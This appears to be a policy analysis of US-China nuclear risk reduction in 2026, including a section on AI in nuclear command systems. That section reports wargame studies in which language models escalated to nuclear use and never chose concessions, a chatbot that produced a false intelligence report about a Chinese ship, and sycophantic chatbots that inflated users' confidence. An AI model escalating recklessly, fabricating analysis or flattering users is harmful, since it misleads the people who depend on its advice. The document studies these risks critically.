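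His account of the danger supports the case for risk reduction. He fears a surprise attack on the United States less than a regional war in which one side, with very little time to decide, misreads a military move as preparation for a total attack. A message from the other side might correct that misreading, whereas more missiles would not. He proposes giving the president more limited nuclear options. The Arms Control Association asks in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) whether this would make regional defence depend increasingly on threats to start a nuclear war.

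Some supporters of a larger force consider Colby too soft. NBC News reported that the review would give damage limitation less weight, and a senior congressional staff member told the network that such a review was badly out of line with Trump's position. Colby told the Omaha audience that, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". That comes close to accepting mutual vulnerability, as Wu Riqiang wants Washington to do.

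The prospects for limits depend more on whether the United States keeps damage limitation as an aim than on whether it holds talks. Under that aim, every new Chinese silo creates a demand for American warheads, which makes a ceiling look dangerous. A ceiling would be much easier to accept if the United States dropped the aim, because it could then leave many of those silos untargeted. The Arms Control Association thinks dropping it could remove the justification for enlarging the strategic force.

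Another argument for arming first is that a larger force would give American negotiators something to trade. The best precedent is the INF Treaty. NATO began deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Europe in late 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of talks, and four years later both sides agreed to eliminate the whole class. But that success also required a new Soviet leader. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* argues for pursuing arms control now because a build-up offers no leverage in the near term. This is convincing for new missiles and submarines, which take years to build, but less so for warheads in storage, which the United States could load much sooner. Loading them, though, would also strengthen China's argument that the largest arsenals must shrink first.

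### What Xi gained from the summits

Several analysts think Xi got more from his meetings with Trump in 2026 than Trump did. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, said after Shenzhen that Xi had achieved his goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought China had won strategic room on Taiwan and through looser technology restrictions, while the United States had made no strategic gains. Daily Sabah published both comments in *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand*.

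Others had reached similar judgments earlier in the year. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute summed up the September summit as "pageantry and procrastination" in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*. Wang Xiangwei, a former editor of the South China Morning Post, was more positive about the May meeting in *Few deals from Trump-Xi summit, but it’s the underlying shift that matters*, but he also thought status was its main result. He wrote that the meeting marked a new normal in which America recognised China as its peer, and noted Trump's use of the term "G2" for the two countries.

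These judgments are credible about status, but they concern trade, Taiwan and technology more than nuclear weapons. To show that the nuclear dialogue itself rewarded China's build-up, a critic would need evidence that the larger arsenal had secured Beijing's place in it. The timing suggests that it had not. According to ECFR, Trump tried to bring China into three-way arms control talks during his first term, when China's stockpile was about a third of its present size. China could have joined then but refused. The Arms Control Association says nuclear weapons were apparently on the Shenzhen agenda because Trump insisted.

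Talks would give China time only if they led the United States to delay something useful. Colby's modernisation programme is going ahead. A version of the same Shenzhen report, HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, notes that an American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. Washington was evidently able to talk and apply pressure at the same time.

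Taiwan is a more serious concern. An administration that values a dialogue may delay an arms sale to protect it, and Beijing showed that it will link the two when it suspended the consultations in 2024. Wang's remark about Taiwan suggests that some analysts think Washington is already holding back. But the nuclear dialogue is a minor reason for any such restraint compared with the trade truce and rare earths, and cancelling it would not remove those larger reasons.

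Defenders of the summit compare its results with the worse situation that preceded it. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article, concedes that a channel without a date is thin but points out that in February there was no channel. It also reports that a Council on Foreign Relations assessment called the promise of dialogue a reasonable down payment on stability. The article's title overstates the result, since nothing in the declaration slows warhead production. The article's own test is whether the governments use the December G20 summit to name negotiators and set a first date.

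### From the 1963 hotline to the 1972 limits

The Cold War is the usual example of small steps leading to large ones. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 the two superpowers reached what Knox calls the first formal agreements limiting the numbers and types of deployed strategic weapons. This sequence is consistent with small steps leading to large ones, but it doesn't show that the hotline caused the later agreements.

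The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the hotline and the test ban better than the idea that the first led to the second. During the crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, which showed the need for a faster link, and the fright gave both leaders a reason to reduce tension. In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy spoke of the proposed line and announced high-level test ban talks in Moscow. The hotline can't have helped the test ban by carrying messages, because it began operating on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the signing. It also didn't open the way to test ban negotiations, which had been going on since 1958, though success in negotiating the link may have encouraged both governments that summer.

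The crisis also explains only part of what happened. American officials had proposed a direct link before it, and the test ban succeeded partly because its negotiators left out underground explosions. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Coe and Vaynman describe this obstacle, and a hotline does not remove it.

The 1972 limits are even harder to trace to the hotline, which already existed when Lyndon Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. By 1972 both sides had satellites that could count silos, and the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Neither change came from the hotline. The Soviet buildup suggests that the weaker side may agree to a cap only after it has caught up, which would make an early limit on China less likely.

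Small and large agreements came close together on two later occasions as well:

| Years | Risk reduction | Limits on tests or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline (June) | Partial test ban (August) |
| 1971–72 | Agreement on nuclear accidents and a better hotline (September 1971) | Limits on missiles and missile defences (May 1972) |
| 1987–88 | Nuclear risk reduction centres (September 1987) and missile launch notices (May 1988) | INF Treaty (December 1987) |

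Improved relations could have produced both columns. In the second row, officials worked out the small agreements during the negotiations on limits, so the larger talks also helped produce the small steps. The first agreements may still have made later ones easier by giving diplomats practice and a record of kept promises. But the pattern shows that risk reduction itself depended on political conditions.

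This history does not fully support either group of critics. The hotline did not prevent limits, contrary to what a strong version of the limits-first objection would predict, but arsenals kept growing for years after it was set up. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests underground after the partial ban. This buildup is also evidence against the fear that talks weaken deterrence, since Kennedy and Johnson kept building missiles while they negotiated.

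According to ECFR, Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of Cold War risk reduction measures, even though New START's limits on their nuclear arsenals have expired. Perry World House doubts that the larger structure of superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, so similar measures between the United States and China may not lead to a larger agreement.

### India and Pakistan

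India and Pakistan show that a small step can last for decades without leading to arms limits. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every 1 January. They first exchanged lists in 1992. Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026) traces the agreement to a large Indian military exercise in 1986, which made Pakistan fear a raid like Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Under a 2005 agreement, the two countries also notify each other before testing ballistic missiles.

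Diplomats exchanged the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad on 1 January 2026, for the thirty-fifth consecutive year, according to India's foreign ministry, as reported by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. The exchanges had continued through the 1999 Kargil war and several later crises. The latest came less than eight months after four days of fighting in May 2025, when trade was suspended and senior officials were barely speaking.

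That fighting shows how little the agreement covers. SIPRI, as reported by Pakistan Telegraph, describes an unusually severe crisis in which India struck Pakistani air and missile bases likely to have nuclear-related roles. The lists are secret, but according to Indian Defense News, past disclosures suggest they cover reactors and nuclear laboratories, so the bases were probably not on them. Indian Defense News says both countries have honoured the ban on attacking listed sites. SIPRI also says both took steps to avoid escalation, but there is no evidence that the lists influenced those decisions.

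India and Pakistan have meanwhile developed their arsenals without any agreed limit. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, six years after the first exchange. SIPRI estimates that India went from 180 warheads to 190 during 2025 and may have deployed 12 of them, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). SIPRI had not previously reported any Indian warheads as deployed. Pakistan is developing new delivery systems and accumulating fissile material.

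This record disproves the idea that confidence-building measures lead to limits if governments keep them up long enough. It is weaker evidence on whether such measures help under better conditions. India and Pakistan have an unresolved territorial dispute, and SIPRI finds that India is increasingly focused on weapons that can reach targets throughout China. A limit that satisfied Pakistan could therefore leave India feeling weak against China, much as American opponents of New START's ceilings feared that the United States would be held to Russia's level while China's arsenal grew.

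There is also no good reason to think the lists prevented a cap, since none was close to agreement. The case is fairly reassuring on the deterrence-first worry. India exchanged lists with Pakistan in January 2025 and bombed Pakistani bases in May. The annual exchange may have helped either government's status, but it didn't stop India from using force.

### The five recognised nuclear states

The closest precedent for the Shenzhen dialogue is the P5 process, the regular meetings of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All three governments in the dialogue also take part in these meetings, and the subject is much the same. Kimball finds that the P5 process has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament in 16 years. China led the work on the group's best-known joint product, a glossary of nuclear terms presented in 2015.

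The January 2022 statement was more ambitious. Its title referred to preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races, and the five governments said they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats during the war. China kept building warheads. Perry World House notes that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would also enlarge its arsenal. Nobody can say what the five would have done without the statement, but it did not commit any of them to restraint.

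The joint statement that the five nuclear-weapon states issued on 3 January 2022 is the best evidence that talks can substitute for limits. An NPT review conference had been due to open the next day, but the organisers had just postponed it because of the pandemic. States without nuclear weapons use these conferences to ask what the five have done about disarmament, and the statement gave the five something to show them. The timing suggests a motive for issuing a statement instead of cutting arsenals, but it does not establish that cuts were possible, since in 2022 China was already refusing to negotiate on the size of its arsenal.

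The five-power dialogue also had no mandate to negotiate limits, so its failure to produce any is weak evidence of what officials might achieve with such a mandate. New START came from separate talks between Washington and Moscow in the same year that, by Kimball's account, the dialogue began. The three leaders in Shenzhen likewise did not instruct their officials to discuss the size of arsenals. Leaving out Britain and France makes the group smaller, but they were not the reason the United States, Russia and China failed to agree on numbers.

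## Whether a pledge of human control covers the risks AI adds

The sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima calls for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is only one of the four steps in nuclear command. AI is more likely to be used earlier, when sensors detect a possible attack and officers assess it. A leader with full control of the decision can still make a disastrous choice if software has supplied a false warning.

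### What the Lima sentence leaves out

Experts have mostly discussed using AI in NC3 for strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, which includes guiding weapons more precisely (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, SIPRI, 2025). Governments keep most of the details secret, so the table shows where such software could fit rather than what either country has installed.

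| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick a missile launch out of satellite and radar data | No |
| Assess | Combine sensor readings with intelligence reports and estimate whether an attack is under way | No |
| Decide | Draw up options and predict how the enemy would respond | Only the final choice |
| Transmit | Route orders, check that they are genuine and update targets | Not clearly |

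Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons may offer little protection if decision-support software has already narrowed the options. Suppose that in a crisis, software gives a president a ranked list of three options, all of them nuclear strikes, and leaves out waiting. A president who freely picks one has still made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

The two governments have not said what human control means, even for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that some countries may take it to mean a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the system takes it. Others may accept a human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it. With only a human on the loop, a system could launch because an officer failed to intervene in time. A leader could also order software in peacetime to retaliate if the capital were destroyed, and then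 claim that a human had made the decision. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of reading the pledge so loosely, but the wording does not rule it out.

Extending the pledge to all of NC3 would not ensure that it covered the same systems in both countries, because they define the term differently. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to software for the technical side of command and control. The American definition also includes awareness of the military situation, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. The two governments could therefore make the same promise while one left out its early warning satellites.

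### How a false warning becomes convincing

Officers who receive an alarm have to judge how likely it is to be real, and the answer depends on more than the quality of the sensor. Let *a* be the chance that an attack is under way before the alarm sounds. Let *h* be the chance that the system raises an alarm during a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises one when nothing has happened. Once the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

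*a* × *h* / (*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, and that a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and has a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a separate sensor of the same accuracy also signals an attack, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. This is why warning centres use ground radar to confirm satellite warnings.

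AI could spoil that check if the same software interprets both sensors, because it might make the same mistake twice. If it always repeats its mistakes, the second report adds no information and the chance of a real attack is still 1 per cent, but officers who think the two reports are independent will believe it is 99 per cent.

Software could also do harm through intelligence analysis, which influences officers' estimate of *a*, the chance of attack. If intelligence reports persuade them that *a* is one in a thousand, a single alarm will seem about 91 per cent likely to be real. An AI-written report that wrongly described enemy preparations could therefore make a later false alarm convincing, even if the warning system contained no AI.

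There are good reasons to expect mistakes. Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little data to train a system to recognise one. Users often cannot tell how a model reached its conclusion, and an enemy might corrupt its training data. Chinese experts share some of these worries. Lu Chuanying, former head of a Shanghai research centre on cyberspace governance, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and cause doubt in an emergency.

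Militaries also fear the opposite error, a false negative, in which the system misses a real attack. Su and colleagues think this fear could drive governments to adopt AI faster and more widely. China probably fears a missed attack more than the United States does, because its nuclear force is smaller. Setting a system to sound the alarm on weaker evidence makes it miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

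### Conventional weapons that can find nuclear forces

Some of the AI that matters most for nuclear stability is outside nuclear forces. In SIPRI's earlier report, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) warn that AI could improve the guidance of long-range conventional missiles and the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers, which could push the country that owns the launchers towards using nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

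For Beijing, an American AI program that searched satellite pictures for missile-carrying trucks would threaten the share of China's warheads that could survive a first strike. China's whole case for secrecy rests on protecting that share. The program would comply with the Lima pledge of human control because it would make no nuclear decision, but Chinese planners might still regard it as more dangerous than anything the pledge forbids.

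Nobody has shown publicly that such tracking works well enough to disarm China, which can hide mobile missiles under cover or among decoys. But planners may act on the fear that tracking could work that well. In their October report, Su and colleagues say that a government worried about falling behind in AI might diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, which would make it more dependent on the detection systems discussed above. They add that states without nuclear weapons could also use AI-enabled weapons or cyber operations against NC3, so a bilateral pledge would address only part of the problem.

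If China confirmed the broader commitment that Bessent described after Shenzhen, a human would have to approve a conventional strike on missile launchers, but software could still find the launchers.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what chatbots would recommend or do in a nuclear crisis. These chatbots are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and generate language. An influential early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation,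 but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action, sometimes with little warning.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model went through these stages:

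1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. Their options, described in words with no numerical ranking, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

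At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to signalling, which is milder than using a weapon. In the study, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent. Accounts that mention only signalling understate the result.

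None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios in which they appeared.

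The game's design encouraged some of this behaviour. Every contest produced a winner, one leader was written to be unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and the players in one scenario were told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that follows instructions well would probably play such a part aggressively.

### A larger test with a different result

No one has yet published an exact repeat of Payne's study, but a much larger one addressed a related question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists. Half concerned a crisis or war, and the rest dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt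 described the stakes, then asked every version five times with the answers in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in nearly two-thirds of Payne's games but almost never in the larger test.

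Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counted whole games, while the larger test counted single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 2 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length, still far below GPT-5.2's actual 64 per cent. The rest of the gap probably reflects the setting, because the larger test had no rival who kept escalating and no game to win. The model's rate of nuclear use depends on the situation, so neither figure is its true rate.

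The more worrying result for decision support is how inconsistent the models were. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the answer options had changed. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite.

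The answers also varied with the country being advised. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. In a small follow-up in which the models could reject all the listed options, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its no-first-use policy. If American officers used such a model to predict Chinese behaviour, it might present Beijing's declared policy as a forecast.

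### What the simulations can show about real command systems

The sharpest critique of this research is *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), by Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that wargames are for studying human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models shows only how language models behave. Payne largely agrees, and Panda and Reddie call his study more careful than the headlines about it.

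Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible explanation for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and contains much less on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. The explanation fits Payne's results, but Panda and Reddie have not tested it and admit that reasoning about why a model behaves as it does is uncertain.

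Their objection rules out using these games to predict what Xi or Trump would do. It has less force when assessing a human control pledge, because there the software's behaviour is what matters. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such programs already advise human strategists.

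The bigger problem is that neither experiment included a person for the models to advise. A real officer could question or ignore a recommendation, or ask for other options. A military system would also have its own instructions and secret data, and Jensen and colleagues say that such a system needs its own tests because it may behave differently from the public model. They did not put their scenarios to human experts, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. In an earlier study that did compare the two, using a US-China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

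Jensen and colleagues also wrote all their prompts in English. They cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so the same model might give different advice to a Chinese officer working in Chinese. These experiments are good evidence that current language models can give unstable and sometimes extreme advice, but they cannot show how often such advice would get past the people and procedures in a real command centre.

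### Whether people correct the software

The human control pledge depends on the human exercising independent judgement. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a version of that assumption in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

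The participants were members of the public making a quick judgement with nothing at stake, so we cannot infer from the result how a trained missile warning officer would behave. But it does suggest that brief training in AI could be worse than none if it gives officers confidence without much understanding.

More recent work on chatbots suggests the same. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people put less and less effort into checking a chatbot's answers. Some relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users made them more confident but no closer to the truth.

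Petrov reported a malfunction in 1983 partly because he distrusted a new and crude system. Someone in his position today might work with software that had been right every day for years and explained its conclusion in fluent sentences. A pledge to keep a human in control would not make that person any more likely to doubt a false warning.

Governments may also have an incentive to weaken human control deliberately. Payne cites a 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when they are backed by an automated system, because the leader has less room to back down. A government that accepted this reasoning would have a reason to break the pledge publicly.

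### The false report about a Chinese ship

The closest known example of AI misleading officers in a confrontation between the two countries involves a cargo ship. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, citing four sources, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the fullest retelling.

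In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an analyst at an American special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying information, found the error and called off the operation.

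CNN's report is credible but unconfirmed. It cited four sources, a fair number for a story of this kind, but did not name them. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responsible for special operations in the Pacific commented. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), published the following month, still relied entirely on CNN, and repetition of this kind adds no evidence.

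Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, what the cargo really was or who noticed the mistake. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the intelligence. According to its headline, the report put "nuclear arms" on board, which goes well beyond components for a weapons programme.

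The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from one source and is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy followed it for weeks until a search in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea would have been more provocative, particularly during a war, and could have caused a serious crisis if anyone had been hurt. The *Yinhe* case also shows that American intelligence made this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

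AI probably made the 2026 error quicker to produce and harder to spot, because a report in the standard format looks the same whether or not an analyst has checked the evidence. Checks on the information failed to catch the error until the last moment, but humans were in control throughout. One asked the question, others ordered the operation and others stopped it. The episode would not have breached the Lima sentence, because it involved no decision about nuclear use, and it would not clearly have breached a broader promise to keep humans in charge of military action.

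### The case that AI could lower the risk

Better software could also prevent mistakes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that AI could process large amounts of sensor data much faster than people can and so give leaders more time to respond. Even a few minutes matter because leaders have so little time between a warning and an order. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from six minutes to two, a leader would have four more minutes to call the other side or wait for a reading from another radar.

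AI might also reduce false alarms. If it lowered the rate in the earlier example from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, officers would have a tenth as many to dismiss. But on a quiet day about nine out of ten single alarms would still be false, so officers would need to stay just as sceptical with much less practice at dismissing them.

Leo Keay, a researcher, thinks AI is most useful for exploring how a war might escalate, long before anyone has to decide. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, he runs hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, using AI models supplied with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. In his results, nuclear use usually begins when one side is about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival is in danger. It mostly stays limited and rarely produces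 a clear victory. Keay argues that refusing such tools would leave planners with only a few historical crises and a handful of wargames to learn from.

Keay reports that his own exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but this is weaker support than it appears because he had given the model insights from such exercises. Still, his argument for peacetime use is sound. An analyst who has months to examine a surprising result can discard it, and neither the Lima sentence nor any broader pledge under discussion would forbid this work. Panda and Reddie likewise see AI as a useful aid for writing scenarios and analysing what human players did.

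The case for AI in warning systems is weaker. Whether faster assessment gives a leader more time depends on how the military uses it. Commanders might use the extra minutes to think, or they might plan to launch sooner. Su and colleagues describe AI as both speeding up nuclear decision-making and improving warning, and the same system could do both. The best arrangement would use AI to flag possible attacks and look for innocent explanations, while a separate sensor and a person who had not seen the software's conclusion confirmed the warning. That would keep most of the benefit and preserve the independence that confirmation requires.

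### What governments have already promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The promises differ in how much of NC3 they cover:

| Commitment | Who supports it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Paper for the NPT review conference, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
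| Blueprint of the REAIM summit, September 2024 | More than 60 countries | The same, in the same words |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision itself |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | United States | Human action in carrying out a president's decision, and checks that orders are genuine |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | A large majority of states | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems that include AI |

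The word "informing" in the 2022 paper, as in the American policy of that year, extends the pledge of human control to detection and assessment. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan find another useful commitment in the paper, although it does not mention AI. The three governments promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This addresses the real danger more directly than a promise about who launches the weapons.

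China attended the September 2024 summit in Seoul, part of the international REAIM series on responsible military AI, but did not endorse its blueprint. Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence in Lima. Beijing may have objected to covering the information that reaches a leader, but the blueprint contained much else about military AI, so China may instead have objected to another part of it or to the forum.

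Washington's allies have had doubts about the broader wording too. A draft American declaration on military AI in February 2023 included it, but the final version that November did not. American officials said consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed much more discussion. Fifty-eight states had endorsed the final version by November 2024.

The American statute states a policy that AI should not weaken certain nuclear safeguards, but it sets no penalty. Because it emphasizes carrying out a president's decision, it is strongest on the last step, transmitting that decision, where the Lima sentence is unclear. It deals less with whether the information the president receives is accurate.

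The UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications is not binding. It asks nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that such systems will remain under human control and will not start a nuclear decision on their own. Roughly 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The United States was therefore willing to promise human control on its own terms but not to support a text in which states without nuclear weapons had a say.

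### Broader pledges and how to check them

Several ideas would go further than Lima without limiting the number of weapons. The main ones are:

- **The 2022 wording:** China would accept human control over actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision.
- **No AI-only warning:** neither country would treat an attack as confirmed on the basis of AI analysis alone.
- **Testing standards:** each would test AI for reliability before using it in or near nuclear command, and compare methods with the other.
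- **Automated barriers:** each would build software so that it cannot carry a crisis past a set point, such as changing a missile's target or raising an alert level, until a human approves.

Neither government could check how the other's officers use computers any better than it can check the Lima pledge of human control, because satellite images would not show it. Automated barriers would also be hard to verify. Inspectors would need to read the code of a nuclear command system, which would reveal to a rival how to attack it. Even a demonstration would prove little, since engineers could change the software the next day. Governments would still have reasons to build such barriers for their own protection.

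Outsiders could partly see a government's testing standards if it published its methods and named the office responsible, and they could see whether that office had enough staff. The United States would start badly on staffing. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has lost staff while trying to develop clearer testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the department's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

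Outsiders can test the commercial models too. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and responses, so a Chinese laboratory could rerun the test on an American model, and an American laboratory could rerun it on a Chinese model. The results would be more informative if militaries use lightly modified commercial products. A former senior American official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A public test would still miss changes made for secret use, and a good average score would not show how a system would behave in a particular crisis.

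Outsiders can check more of the promise not to rely on AI alone for warning of an attack than of the other promises. Zhou Bo's proposal to confine AI to a supporting role in assessing threats is similar. Foreign analysts can see whether a country has both large ground radars and warning satellites, and therefore whether it has the means to confirm an alarm, but not whether the same software interprets both or whether officers would wait for the second reading. The two governments could partly address this by describing in general terms which kinds of evidence must agree before a warning reaches a leader, without revealing where their sensors are weak.

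China is already building both kinds of sensor, so the promise would require little new equipment. But Beijing would have to discuss how it confirms an attack, which is closely tied to its plans for early warning counterstrikes. Su and colleagues suggest a more modest first step, in which nuclear-armed states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. American officials might name automated launch on warning, and Chinese officials would probably name the tracking of mobile missiles. Washington would be reluctant to restrict that tracking, but it would at least learn which of its own programs was most likely to make a Chinese commander launch early.

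## Whether hotlines and launch notices work between rivals

Washington and Moscow have exchanged crisis messages and launch notices for decades, including during periods of severe hostility. Washington and Beijing have telephone lines and regular military meetings, but Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to use them when relations were at their worst, and China notifies the United States of missile tests only when it chooses to. This difference depends less on the equipment than on who is allowed to send and answer messages and what an answer would appear to concede.

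### The hotline in 1967 and 1973

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 connected teleprinters rather than telephones in the Pentagon and Moscow, and each side wrote in its own language. Writing gave leaders time to consult their advisers and reduced the risk that an interpreter would get a phrase wrong.

American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could have mistaken the flight for the start of an American intervention against Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate,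 and Kosygin passed the explanation to Cairo.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and he also moved American warships closer to Syria. The hotline was therefore as useful for threats as for reassurance, although a written threat is clearer than one that analysts have to infer from ship movements.

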